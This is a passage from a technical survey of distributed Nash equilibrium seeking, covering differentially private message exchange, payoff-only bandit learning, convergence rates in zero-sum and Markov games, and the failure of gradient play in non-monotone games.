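The leaks from successive rounds add up. If gradients never exceed $C$ in size, a changed cost function can shift the message after round $k$ by up to $2C\alpha_k$, where $\alpha_k$ is the step size, so the total is at most

$$\varepsilon = \sum_k \frac{2C\alpha_k}{\theta_k}.$$

With constant steps and constant noise, this bound grows without limit.

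Constant noise also prevents the players from finding the equilibrium. In this method the noise enters the averaging and no later step removes it, so the sum of the estimates drifts from the true total. With three firms and noise of scale 0.1, the typical drift after 100 rounds is about 2.4 units, in a market whose equilibrium total is 9. Shrinking the noise over time limits the drift, but then the steps must shrink even faster to keep the sum finite.

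Ye and colleagues therefore let both shrink geometrically, with steps $\alpha_0r^k$ and noise scales $\theta_0s^k$, where $r < s < 1$. The total leak is then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2C\alpha_0 s}{\theta_0(s - r)}.$$

Such steps add up to only $\alpha_0/(1-r)$, so play can stop short of the equilibrium. For strongly monotone games, Ye and colleagues bounded the final mean squared distance from equilibrium. With the other settings fixed, the bound grows like $1/\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

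The formula requires a lot of noise in a small market. Suppose the steps add up to 5, enough to cut the gaps between firms' outputs below 1% without noise, and gradients lie between $-12$ and 12. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the initial noise scale must then exceed 120 to hide outputs of about 3, whatever the decay rates.

*Communication-efficient and Differentially-private Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Linear Convergence* (2024) combines Laplace noise with message compression, so players send less data. It proves $\varepsilon$-differential privacy and geometric convergence, but again only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

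### Weakening the links between players

Wang and Nedić kept the noise and gradually reduced its influence. Their players update by

$$x_i' = \Pi\left[x_i - \lambda_kF_i(x_i, v_i)\right], \qquad v_i' = v_i + \gamma_k\sum_j L_{ij}(m_j - m_i) + x_i' - x_i,$$

where $m_j$ is player $j$'s noisy message and $L_{ij} = L_{ji}$ is the weight on a link. Each player compares its neighbours' messages with its own noisy message, not with its true estimate. Whatever the noise adds to one player's estimate, it subtracts from a neighbour's, so the estimates always average to the true average. The factor $\gamma_k$ shrinks, but slowly enough that information still spreads.

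Wang and Nedić proved that play converges to the exact equilibrium with probability 1 in strictly monotone games with bounded actions, provided that

$$\sum\gamma_k = \infty, \quad \sum\lambda_k = \infty, \quad \sum\gamma_k^2 < \infty, \quad \sum\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\gamma_k} < \infty,$$

and the noise variances multiplied by $\gamma_k^2$ also have a finite sum. The noise may even grow over time, which keeps the total $\varepsilon$ finite. Wang and Başar (2024), in *Ensuring both Almost Sure Convergence and Differential Privacy in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, proved the corresponding result for strongly monotone games in which players exchange full lists over one-way links. There the total $\varepsilon$ is finite if the sum of $\lambda_k/\theta_k$ is. Wang (2022), in *Ensure Differential Privacy and Convergence Accuracy in Consensus Tracking and Aggregative Games*, covered games with shared limits.

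These methods reach the exact equilibrium with a finite privacy budget, but a smaller budget still slows convergence. In strongly monotone games, Wang and Nedić's bound on the squared distance to equilibrium falls like $\lambda_k/\gamma_k$, which is $1/(k\gamma_k)$ when $\lambda_k = 1/k$.

- With $\gamma_k = k^{-0.9}$, the noise scale can grow like $k^{0.3}$. The sum of $\lambda_k/\theta_k$ is then 3.9, but cutting the squared distance to a tenth takes $10^{10}$ times as many rounds.
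- With $\gamma_k = k^{-0.6}$, the same improvement takes about 300 times as many rounds. The noise scale must now grow more slowly than $k^{0.1}$, and at $k^{0.05}$ the sum is 20.6.

The total $\varepsilon$ also depends on a constant that reflects how long play takes to come close to the equilibrium. Wang and Başar prove that this constant exists but do not compute it, so a player can't tell in advance whether $\varepsilon$ will be 0.1 or 10.

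### What exact convergence gives away

The guarantees have a larger gap because of how they define adjacent games. Wang and Nedić, and Wang and Başar, require the two versions of a player's cost to behave identically near the equilibrium. Linear production costs of 0 and 1 per unit give different gradients everywhere, so the definition excludes a change from one to the other, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the messages reveal it.

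The noisy messages can still reveal firm 1's production cost. An eavesdropper on all links can add up every mixing term $\gamma_kL_{ij}(m_j - m_i)$ that has entered firm 1's estimate and subtract the sum from firm 1's latest message, which leaves firm 1's current output plus fresh noise. As the output settles, the noise averages out over many rounds, even if its scale grows at the permitted rate. Firm 2 can do this alone because it is firm 1's only neighbour. It finds that firm 1 makes 2.25 units, and firm 2's own estimate gives a total output of 8.75. Firm 1's gradient is zero at equilibrium, so its production cost is $12 - 8.75 - 2.25 = 1$.

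Wang and Nedić acknowledge that a player with a single neighbour may reveal information to that neighbour. But their guarantee does protect the cost function away from equilibrium, such as what firm 1 would pay to open a second factory if it made more than 5 units.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games*, call this form of privacy weak because, if payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, knowing them in a small region is enough to know them everywhere. They define adjacency without the exception, for games in which each player's payoff is the average of its payoffs in two-player games against its neighbours. Two such games are adjacent if they differ in the payoffs of one pair, by any amount within the range from $-1$ to 1.

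Under this definition, accuracy and privacy conflict. Let $\zeta$ be the average amount that a player could gain by deviating from the strategies a method finds. Liu and colleagues proved that if the eavesdropper sees all messages, then for any number of players from 12 up there are games where

$$\zeta \ge \min\left\{\frac{3e^{-2\varepsilon}}{112}, \frac{1}{112}\right\}.$$

Getting $\zeta$ below $1/112$ therefore requires $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.55, however many players there are. Here $\varepsilon$ is measured by Rényi differential privacy, a related standard. If accuracy is measured by distance to equilibrium, a similar limit applies even when the eavesdropper sees only one player's messages. In a two-action game, a small shift in one player's mix, from 51% to 49%, can reverse the other's best reply. Along a chain of such games, one changed payoff can move everyone's equilibrium strategy,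 so an accurate answer reveals the change.

They also found a case without the conflict. The eavesdropper taps only one player's messages, and accuracy means that players can gain little by deviating from the record of past play, a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium. In this case, both $\zeta$ and $\varepsilon$ go to zero as the number of players grows, but slowly. If everyone's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of players, halving the bounds takes about 100 times as many players, ignoring logarithms. In simulations with 128 to 2,048 players, the possible gains from deviating stayed above 0.2.

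### Randomising when and what players send

Random rounding can replace added noise. Suppose a player may send only multiples of 15 and its estimate is 50. It sends 45 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3, so the average is 50. Changing the estimate by $\Delta$ changes these probabilities by at most $\Delta/15$. Earlier methods based on rounding had a $(0,\delta)$ privacy guarantee in each round, but over an unlimited number of rounds it weakened to $(0,1)$, which gives no privacy.

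In *Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games*, Meng and Ma (2026) also randomise when players send messages. In each round, a player measures the gap $\rho$ between its estimate and the last value it sent. It then draws a random number between $a$ and 1 and sends a new rounded value only if the draw exceeds $\sigma e^{-\kappa\rho^2/\gamma_k}$, where $\sigma$ and $\kappa$ are fixed settings. A larger gap makes a message more likely, but an eavesdropper can't infer the gap from the timing alone. Neighbours keep using the last value they received.

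The rest follows Wang and Nedić's method, including the shrinking $\gamma_k$, and play converges to the exact equilibrium under the same conditions on $\gamma_k$ and $\lambda_k$. Round $k$ is $(0, \delta_k)$-differentially private with

$$\delta_k = \left(\frac{\sigma}{1 - a}\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{e\gamma_k}} + \frac1h\right)\frac{B\lambda_k^2}{\gamma_k},$$

where $h$ is the rounding interval. The fraction on the right bounds how far a changed cost function can move the player's estimate, and $B$ is another constant that the proof doesn't compute. The bracket converts that movement into a change in probability, with one term for the timing and one for the rounding.

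Over many rounds the $\delta_k$ add up. Their total is finite if the sum of $\lambda_k^2/\gamma_k^{3/2}$ is, and Meng and Ma point out that a large enough $h$ and a small enough $\kappa$ bring the total below 1. In their own simulation, however, the total is well above 1. Five energy users, each consuming between 40 and 63 units, round to multiples of 15, and Meng and Ma report $\delta_k = 0.046$ at round 1,500. Every earlier $\delta_k$ is larger, so the total is at least $1{,}500 \times 0.046 = 69$, and adding up the formula gives roughly 260. A total above 1 guarantees no privacy, though the true leak may be smaller than the bound.

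Keeping the total below 1 forever with the same steps would require a rounding interval of more than 5,000. A user consuming 50 units would then send 0 about 99 times in 100 and 5,000 otherwise. The players would still converge in theory, but they would need a very long time to average out such messages.

Meng and Ma also require adjacent costs to agree near the equilibrium. In their energy game, users would naturally want to hide their preferred consumption, but changing it changes the gradient everywhere, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover it. In simulation, the mechanism did greatly increase the errors of one attack, which estimates a user's gradient from the messages. It also reduced communication, with users sending messages in only 7% to 9% of rounds.

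### Encryption, silence and public actions

Cryptography hides messages without distorting them. With homomorphic encryption, for example, a player can average numbers it can't read, so the method converges as it would without privacy protection. Encryption requires extra computation and communication, which is why Wang and Nedić present the lack of it as an advantage of their method. It also doesn't stop anyone who learns the answer from reasoning backwards from it, as firm 2 did. Another approach gives players correlated noise that cancels across the network, but Wang and Başar note that it works only on certain networks.

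Differential privacy can also require players to trust each other. According to *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2024), the usual definition relies on players cooperating to mask their messages, while a stricter one, local differential privacy, lets each player protect itself without relying on the others' noise.

Players who learn from their own payoffs alone send no messages that an eavesdropper could intercept. Their actions may still be visible, though, and adding noise to messages doesn't hide actions. A firm could randomise its output instead, but this would lower its profit. If firm 1's production cost were 0 instead of 1, its equilibrium output would be 3 instead of 2.25. To limit the privacy loss from one observation of its output to $\varepsilon = 1$, it would need to add Laplace noise of scale 0.75. With its rivals' outputs fixed, this would cost it an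 average of 1.1 per round out of a profit of 5.1, and each further observation would add another 1 to $\varepsilon$.

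## Learning from payoffs alone (2012 onwards)

A player can avoid exchanging messages by learning only from the costs it incurs. In each round it plays an action, observes a single cost and adjusts its next action. It doesn't need to know its own cost function, how many other players there are, or even that it is in a game. But it can't compute its gradient without that information, so it must estimate the gradient from the observed costs.

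### A gradient from a single cost

Suppose player $i$'s action is a list of $d$ numbers and it wants its gradient at $x_i$. It draws a random direction $z_i$ of length 1 and plays $x_i + \delta z_i$, where $\delta$ is small. The other players do the same at the same time. To first order, player $i$ sees the cost

$$J_i(x + \delta z) \approx J_i(x) + \delta\langle \nabla_i J_i(x), z_i\rangle + \delta\sum_{j \ne i}\langle \nabla_j J_i(x), z_j\rangle.$$

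Now multiply this by $z_i$ and average over the random directions. The first term vanishes because $z_i$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The last term vanishes because the other players draw their directions independently. The middle term leaves $\delta\nabla_iJ_i(x)/d$, because the average of $z_iz_i^\top$ is the identity matrix divided by $d$. So the estimate

$$\hat g_i = \frac{d}{\delta}\,J_i(x + \delta z)\,z_i$$

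equals the gradient on average, apart from the error in the first-order approximation. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, showed that this bias is at most of order $\delta$ if the gradients are Lipschitz. The estimate's expected squared length, however, grows like $1/\delta^2$, because the player divides its whole cost by $\delta$.

In the two-firm market, each firm's action is one number, so the firm tosses a coin to decide whether to make $\delta$ more or $\delta$ less. Suppose both firms are at the equilibrium of 4 and $\delta = 0.1$. When firm 1 tries 4.1, its gradient estimate is $-155.8$ or $-164$, depending on what firm 2 tries. When firm 1 tries 3.9, the estimate is 156 or 163.8. The four estimates average to zero, the true gradient, but each is off by about 160. With $\delta = 0.01$, each would be off by about 1,600.

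Bravo and colleagues point out that a firm in a game can't learn its slope by trying a little more, then a little less, and comparing, because the other players' trials change its cost function in between. If both firms try 4.1 and then 3.9, firm 1 earns 15.58 and then 16.38. It concludes that extra output costs it 4 per unit, when the true slope is zero. If the firms kept moving their trials together, they would settle at 3 units each, the output that maximises their joint profit. They avoid this if each firm chooses its trial directions independently at random.

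### Extremum seeking

Control engineers had already solved a continuous-time version of the problem. Extremum seeking finds the best setting of a machine by wiggling the setting and watching the output. Frihauf, Krstić and Başar extended it to games in a 2012 paper. Each player adds a sine wave $a\sin(\omega_it)$ to its action, multiplies the cost it measures by $(2/a)\sin(\omega_it)$, and moves its action in the direction opposite to the result. The product averages over time to the player's gradient. Each player needs its own frequency because products of sine waves with different frequencies average to zero, so the other players' sine waves drop out.

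In the classical version the wiggling never stops, so the players keep oscillating around the equilibrium. *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-Cooperative Differential Games* (Zahedi, Khayatian and colleagues, 2020) makes the amplitude of the wiggling shrink exponentially to zero, and players still measure only their own payoffs.

Extremum seeking follows gradient play on average, so it can also fail in games that are monotone but not strongly monotone. In *An extremum seeking algorithm for monotone Nash equilibrium problems*, Krilašević and Grammatico (2021) give an example where the standard scheme fails but their own, based on the golden ratio algorithm, reaches the equilibrium. Like the optimistic step, the golden ratio algorithm needs only one gradient at a time.

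Actions that take effect late cause a further difficulty. A player can compensate by predicting how its gradient will change during the delay. But *Extremum Seeking Control* (2026) explains that a player can learn from its own payoff only how its gradient responds to its own action, not to the others' actions. The guarantee therefore assumes diagonal dominance, meaning that each player's own action affects its gradient more than all the others' actions combined.

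### Rates in strongly monotone games

Small trials reduce the bias but increase the noise. Bravo and colleagues proved that if the step sizes $\eta_t$ and trial sizes $\delta_t$ both shrink to zero and satisfy

$$\sum\eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum\eta_t\delta_t < \infty, \qquad \sum\frac{\eta_t^2}{\delta_t^2} < \infty,$$

play converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 in strictly monotone games with bounded actions. The second condition limits the accumulated bias and the third the accumulated noise. Players also have to keep $x_i$ far enough from the edge of the allowed set to leave room for the trial.

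They also proved a convergence rate for strongly monotone games. With steps of order $1/t$, the noise contributes a squared error of order $1/(t\delta^2)$, and they bounded the bias's contribution by a multiple of $\delta$. The two terms have the same order when $\delta$ is of order $t^{-1/3}$, which gives an expected squared distance to equilibrium of order $t^{-1/3}$.

The rate improves with a more careful analysis. The error a biased gradient causes is proportional to the bias times the distance to equilibrium, which is also shrinking, so the bias contributes only about $\delta^2$ to the squared error. Balancing $\delta^2$ against $1/(t\delta^2)$ gives $\delta$ of order $t^{-1/4}$ and a squared error of order $t^{-1/2}$. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* proved this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a method that adjusts how far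 each trial moves in each direction to the room left in the player's action set. Each player's regret also grows at the best possible rate, $\sqrt T$. No method can converge faster in general, because even a single player minimising its own cost from noisy measurements can't.

A squared distance of order $t^{-1/2}$ means a distance of order $t^{-1/4}$, so getting within 0.01 of the equilibrium takes on the order of $10^8$ rounds, ignoring constants. At the 2018 rate it takes $10^{12}$ rounds, and with noisy gradients it takes $10^4$.

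The constants can be large too. For the two firms, with steps of $1/t$ and the best fixed trial size, a calculation near the equilibrium gives a squared distance from it of about $50/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 therefore takes about 25 million rounds.

Most of that noise comes from the level of the cost, not its slope. A player can subtract any number from its observed cost without changing the average of its estimate, as long as it fixes the number before the trial. If each firm subtracts its usual cost of $-16$, its estimates near equilibrium fall from about 160 in size to about 4. They also stop growing as $\delta$ shrinks, because only the effect of the rival's trial remains. By the same calculation, the firms would need about 640 rounds instead of 25 million.

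This works only if the firms measure their costs exactly. If the price fluctuates for outside reasons, dividing by $\delta$ magnifies the fluctuations whatever number the firm subtracts. *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium* (2023) shows that the squared distance to equilibrium falls like $t^{-1/2}$ when each update uses one cost measurement and like $1/t$ when it uses two, the same rate as with noisy gradients.

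### Games that are only monotone

Without strong monotonicity, nothing offsets the outward drift of gradient play in games like $xy$, and noisy gradient estimates increase this drift. One remedy is to add a small strongly convex term to each player's cost and shrink it over time. The game is then strongly monotone in every round, and its equilibrium moves slowly towards an equilibrium of the original game. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (2019) gave a payoff-only method that converges in monotone games, but did not include a convergence rate.

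*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, proved the first rate. Its players use two extra functions. A barrier $h$ grows without limit at the edge of the allowed set and keeps the trials inside it. A convex function $p$, which must curve less than every player's cost, stabilises the updates. The distance to the set of equilibria, measured by

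$$D_p(x, y) = p(x) - p(y) - \langle\nabla p(y), x - y\rangle,$$

then falls like $T^{-1/4}$ on average, and each player's regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$ whatever the others do.

The meaning of this rate depends on $p$. If $p$ is half the squared length of $x$, then $D_p$ is half the squared distance, so the distance falls like $T^{-1/8}$. Reaching a distance of 0.01 then takes about $10^{16}$ rounds. If $p$ is linear, $D_p$ is always zero and the theorem gives no information. When each player's cost is linear in their own action, as in $xy$ and all matrix games, $p$ must be linear. For these games the paper adds an artificial curved term and proves a rate of $T^{-1/6}$ for a different measure, based on how much players could gain by deviating.

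The proof outline also assumes that the game stays monotone after a multiple of $p$ is subtracted from every cost. This holds in two-player zero-sum games but can fail in other games. For example, the game with costs $\tfrac12x_1^2 + x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12x_2^2 + x_1x_2$ is monotone, but subtracting any curved $p$ makes it non-monotone.

The game may also change while the players learn, as when the weather alters demand. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games*, proved that players who observe only their payoffs converge with probability 1 if the games settle to a strictly monotone one. If the games are strongly monotone and keep changing, but slowly enough, the players' average distance from the moving equilibrium goes to zero.

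### Zero-sum matrix games

In a matrix game, a player draws an action $a$ from its mixed strategy with probability $\mu(a)$ and sees the resulting loss $\ell$. It then estimates the loss of $a$ as $\ell/\mu(a)$ and the loss of every other action as zero, using the same estimate as Toonsi and Shamma's payoff-only players. If losses are at most 1, an action with probability 0.001 can therefore get an estimate as high as 1,000.

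The results below measure error by the exploitability gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. After $T$ rounds, the average of past strategies reaches a gap of order $T^{-1/2}$. For the strategies actually played, Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng (2023) proved rates of $T^{-1/8}$ with high probability and $T^{-1/6}$ in expectation. Cai and colleagues (2025) improved the high-probability rate to $T^{-1/5}$ by adapting their method of playing the running average. With this method, players have to estimate each gradient from a batch of rounds, which slows convergence.

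Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, showed that the strategies played can't converge as fast as the average does. In their example, player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and the entry is the probability that player 1 loses 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac23 - \varepsilon & \tfrac13 + \varepsilon \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Player 2's equilibrium mix is half and half for every small $\varepsilon$. Player 1 should choose the first row with probability 0.515 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.485 if $\varepsilon = -0.01$, so it has to find out the sign of $\varepsilon$.

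If player 2 chooses the first column with probability $\tfrac12 + s$, player 1 loses in the first row with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{3} - 2s\varepsilon.$$

At player 2's equilibrium, $s = 0$ and player 1 loses half the time whatever $\varepsilon$ is, so player 1 learns nothing about $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, finding the sign takes on the order of $1/(s\varepsilon)^2$ rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it takes about 40,000 rounds if player 2 always plays the first column ($s = \tfrac12$) and about $10^8$ if $s = 0.01$.

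But if play converges, player 2's deviations must shrink to zero. Keeping the gap near $\varepsilon$ requires $s$ to be about as small as $\varepsilon$. Player 1 then needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, so the gap can't fall faster than $T^{-1/4}$.

Player 2 could instead make large deviations in a small fraction $\pi$ of rounds. Player 1 then needs about $1/(\pi\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. What this costs depends on how the guarantee treats rare large errors. Fiegel and colleagues measured the gap by its $L^p$ size, $(\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}^p])^{1/p}$, which is the ordinary average for $p = 1$ and gives more weight to large errors as $p$ grows. The rare deviations have $L^p$ size of about $\pi^{1/p}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $\pi = \varepsilon^p$, and hence the lower bound

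$$T^{-1/(2+p)} \quad \text{for } 0 < p \le 2.$$

For larger $p$ the bound stays at $T^{-1/4}$.

One of their algorithms matches the bound up to logarithmic factors by exploring in this way. In round $t$, both players explore with probability $t^{-p/(2+p)}$, using a standard payoff-only learning rule, and otherwise play the average strategies learned so far. For $p = 1$, the probability of exploring falls to 1% by round one million. The players must explore in the same rounds, so they need to share a random number at the start. They also still have to compute averages.

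### Removing the shared random number

Their other algorithm adds a penalty of strength $\tau$ that makes the game strongly monotone. The penalty shifts the equilibrium by an amount of order $\tau$, and noise leaves an error of order $1/(\tau\sqrt T)$. Choosing $\tau$ of order $T^{-1/4}$ makes both of order $T^{-1/4}$. The players need no shared number, but they have to fix $T$ in advance, and the rate holds only near the end of the run.

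Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. Their penalty is $-\tau_t\sum_a\log\mu(a)$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The weight $\tau_t$ shrinks roughly like $t^{-1/4}$. The same logarithmic function controls the size of the updates. A loss estimate of $\ell/\mu(a)$ changes the probability $\mu(a)$ by about $\eta\mu(a)^2 \times \ell/\mu(a) = \eta\mu(a)\ell$, so the probability changes by at most a fraction $\eta$, however rare the action was. With high probability, the gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$ in every round at once, up to a logarithmic factor.

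The table translates these rates into rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Gap after $T$ rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 method, high probability | $T^{-1/8}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| 2023 method, in expectation | $T^{-1/6}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Playing the average (2025), high probability | $T^{-1/5}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Exploring together (2025), average gap | $T^{-1/3}$ | $10^6$ |
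| Logarithmic penalty (2026), high probability | $T^{-1/4}$ | $10^8$ |
| Opponent's actions visible (2026), high probability | $T^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ |

The upper and lower bounds shrink at the same rate, but their constants are far apart. When each player has two actions, the 2025 penalty method guarantees an $L^2$ gap of about $7T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ rounds, which is 0.07 after $10^8$ rounds. The lower bound is $T^{-1/4}/236$, or 0.00004. The bounds therefore show how the required number of rounds grows as the target gap gets smaller, but they don't determine how many rounds are needed for a given target.

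The last row shows how much players lose by not seeing the opponent's actions. If player 1 sees which column player 2 draws in each round, it can estimate each entry of the matrix separately, since even an opponent at equilibrium keeps drawing both columns. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) proved a convergence rate of $\sqrt{d/t}$ for $d$ actions per player, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

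### Convex sets and games with states

Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, extended the high-probability $T^{-1/4}$ rate to zero-sum games in which players choose points $x$ and $y$ from any bounded convex sets and the payoff is $\langle x, Ay\rangle$. In their method, players also stay close to a running average of private proposals, and they play in phases.

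Phase $t$ lasts about $t^3$ rounds. In half of them, the player plays its average exactly. In the other half, it mixes in a random exploratory point with weight $1/t^2$. It subtracts the payoffs of the first half from those of the second and divides by $1/t^2$, which leaves the payoff of the exploratory point. The opponent explores with the same small weight, so the division doesn't magnify the noise from the opponent's exploration. After $n$ phases, the gap is of order $1/n$ and about $n^4/4$ rounds have passed, so the gap shrinks at rate $T^{-1/4}$ in the number of rounds $T$.

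The subtraction relies on exact payoffs. In Maiti and colleagues' setting, players see $\langle x, Ay\rangle$ for the points they chose, whereas players in a matrix game see the payoff of one random draw. Maiti and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two rates directly. The lower bound in *The Harder Path* is for random payoffs, so it doesn't show that $T^{-1/4}$ is the best possible rate with exact payoffs.

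In a Markov game, the players' actions also decide which game they face next. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) improved the rate for these games from about $t^{-1/9}$ to $t^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, this reduces the number of rounds needed to reach an error of 0.01 from about $10^{18}$ to $10^8$. The theorem assumes that from any state, play reaches every other state within an average of $L$ rounds, whatever strategies the players use. Each player estimates the value of every state and keeps the estimates it uses for learning fixed until play has visited all the states, so that the game it is learning in each state doesn't change too fast.

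Here the constants matter a great deal. Besides logarithms, the bound contains the factor

$$\frac{(A+B)(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions and $\gamma$ is the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this one's. With two actions each, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L = 3$, the bound after $10^8$ rounds is about 10, which is also the largest gap possible.

The players in Zhang's method exchange no messages, but they see the same states and can infer the same rewards, so they compute identical value estimates and update them at the same times. If an opponent doesn't follow the method but its strategy converges, a player using the method still learns to do as well as the best reply to that strategy.

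### When only some players see gradients

A dominant firm may be able to watch its competitors while small firms see only their own profits. *Asymmetric Learning in Convex Games*, by Wang, Yi and colleagues, studies games with $N$ players, of whom $N_z$ see only their own costs and use the one-point estimate, while the rest follow their exact gradients. The first group's trial moves add noise to the second group's gradients, and the second group's moves change the costs from which the first group learns.

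In strongly monotone games, they proved that the expected squared distance to equilibrium after $T$ rounds is of order

$$N_z^{2/3}N^{2/3}\,T^{-1/3} + (N - N_z)\,T^{-1}.$$

If everyone sees gradients, only the second term remains. If even one player doesn't, the much slower first term applies to the whole group. By this bound, a group of ten needs about 100 times as many rounds when all of them lack gradients as when only one does. The exponent $1/3$ is the same as in Bravo and colleagues' theorem, so a sharper analysis could probably improve it, but Wang and colleagues left that open.

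The players who see gradients do better individually, with regret that grows like $\sqrt T$, compared with $N_z^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ for the others. In a simulated Cournot market with ten firms, the group converged more slowly when more firms lacked gradients, and the firms with gradients got close to their equilibrium outputs sooner than the others.

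## Where gradient play goes in non-monotone games (2018 onwards)

Most convergence guarantees so far require a monotone game. Without monotonicity, gradient play can move away from a Nash equilibrium, settle at a point that is not one, or never settle.

### An equilibrium that repels the players

Let player 1 choose a number $x$ and player 2 a number $y$, with costs

$$J_1 = \tfrac12x^2 + 2xy, \qquad J_2 = \tfrac12y^2 + 2xy.$$

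Each cost is convex in the player's own action. Player 1's best reply to $y$ is $-2y$, and player 2's best reply to $x$ is $-2x$. Only $(0,0)$ satisfies both, so it is the only Nash equilibrium. The game Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 3 and $-1$. Each step of gradient play multiplies the sum $x + y$ by $1 - 3\eta$ and the difference $x - y$ by $1 + \eta$. The difference therefore grows however small the steps are, and players reach the equilibrium only if they start with exactly equal actions.

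If both actions are limited to the range from $-1$ to 1, players who start at $(0.1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$ reach $(1, -1)$ after 32 rounds. Player 1's gradient there is $-1$ and player 2's is 1, so player 1 could lower its cost only by increasing $x$ and player 2 only by decreasing $y$, but both actions are already at their limits. Because each player's cost is convex in its own action, $(1,-1)$ is a Nash equilibrium, and so is $(-1,1)$. Each player's cost is $-1.5$ at either corner and 0 at the origin, so both do better at these corners than at the original equilibrium.

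### An attractor that is not an equilibrium

The opposite failure can occur even in a zero-sum game. Let player 1 choose $x$ to minimise, and player 2 choose $y$ to maximise,

$$f(x,y) = -\tfrac12x^2 + 2xy - \tfrac32y^2.$$

The game Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and both its eigenvalues are 1, so the origin attracts nearby play. But when $y = 0$, player 1's cost is $-x^2/2$, and $x = 0$ is its worst possible action.

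Player 1 stays at zero because of how player 2 reacts. Suppose the players start at $(0.1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$. Player 1 first moves away from zero, reaching about 0.125 after five rounds. Player 2 follows, since its best reply to $x$ is $2x/3$, and a positive $y$ raises player 1's cost at any positive $x$. Player 1 then turns back, and its action is below 0.01 by round 45.

Without limits on the actions, this game has no Nash equilibrium, because player 1 can always lower its cost by moving further out. With actions between $-1$ and 1, the only equilibrium is mixed, with player 1 playing 1 or $-1$ with equal probability and player 2 playing 0. Player 1's expected cost at this equilibrium is $-0.5$. Continuous gradient play instead takes the players from every starting point to the origin, where player 1's cost is 0.

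The outcome also depends on the players' relative step sizes. If player 2's step is less than a third of player 1's, the origin repels play, and the players circle it without settling. In the first example, no choice of step sizes makes the equilibrium attract play, because the determinant of the Jacobian stays negative.

### Which games allow which failure

Mazumdar and colleagues (2018) worked out how common these failures are in games with smooth costs. They considered equilibria where each player's cost curves strictly upwards in its own action and the Jacobian is invertible, which covers almost all cases. The diagonal entries of the Jacobian are then positive, so at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part. Such an equilibrium can't repel play in every direction, but it can be a saddle. If two players each choose one number, the equilibrium is a saddle when the product of the off-diagonal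 entries exceeds the product of the diagonal ones, as in the first example, where $4 > 1$.

| Kind of game | Can a Nash equilibrium be a saddle? | Can play settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | Yes |
| Two-player zero-sum | No | Yes |
| Potential | Yes | No |

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' effects on each other's gradients cancel in the symmetric part of the Jacobian, leaving only each player's own curvature. This curvature is positive at an equilibrium of this kind, so the equilibrium attracts nearby play. In a potential game, the Jacobian is symmetric. If all its eigenvalues are positive, each player's own curvature is positive too, so every such attractor is at least a local Nash equilibrium, where no player gains from a small change in their own strategy.

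The main theorem states that players who start at random almost surely don't converge to a saddle, even if they start very close to it. The proof assumes that every step size is below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds the norm of the Jacobian. Near a saddle, the starting points that lead to it lie on a surface with no volume, like the line $x = y$ in the first example. Small steps make the update reversible, so the points that reach this surface in later rounds also form a set with no volume. The result also holds for noisy gradients, provided the steps shrink suitably, the actions stay bounded and the noise pushes in every direction.

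The theorem doesn't guarantee that players settle somewhere else. Mazumdar and colleagues note that the Lorenz equations, a famous chaotic system, are gradient play in a three-player game. One choice of costs that produces them is

$$J_1 = 10\left(\tfrac12x^2 - xy\right), \quad J_2 = \tfrac12y^2 - xy(28 - z), \quad J_3 = \tfrac43z^2 - xyz.$$

Each player's cost is convex in their own action. The game has three Nash equilibria, all saddles, at the origin and at about $(8.5, 8.5, 27)$ and $(-8.5, -8.5, 27)$. Play wanders around them forever, and two runs that start from nearly the same point soon separate. This can't happen with a single player, because each small gradient step lowers that player's cost.

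### Experiments with linear-quadratic games

To see whether equilibria that repel play are rare, Mazumdar and colleagues sampled linear-quadratic games, a standard test case in control theory. Two players steer a shared state $z$, here a pair of numbers, which follows

$$z(t+1) = Az(t) + B_1u_1(t) + B_2u_2(t).$$

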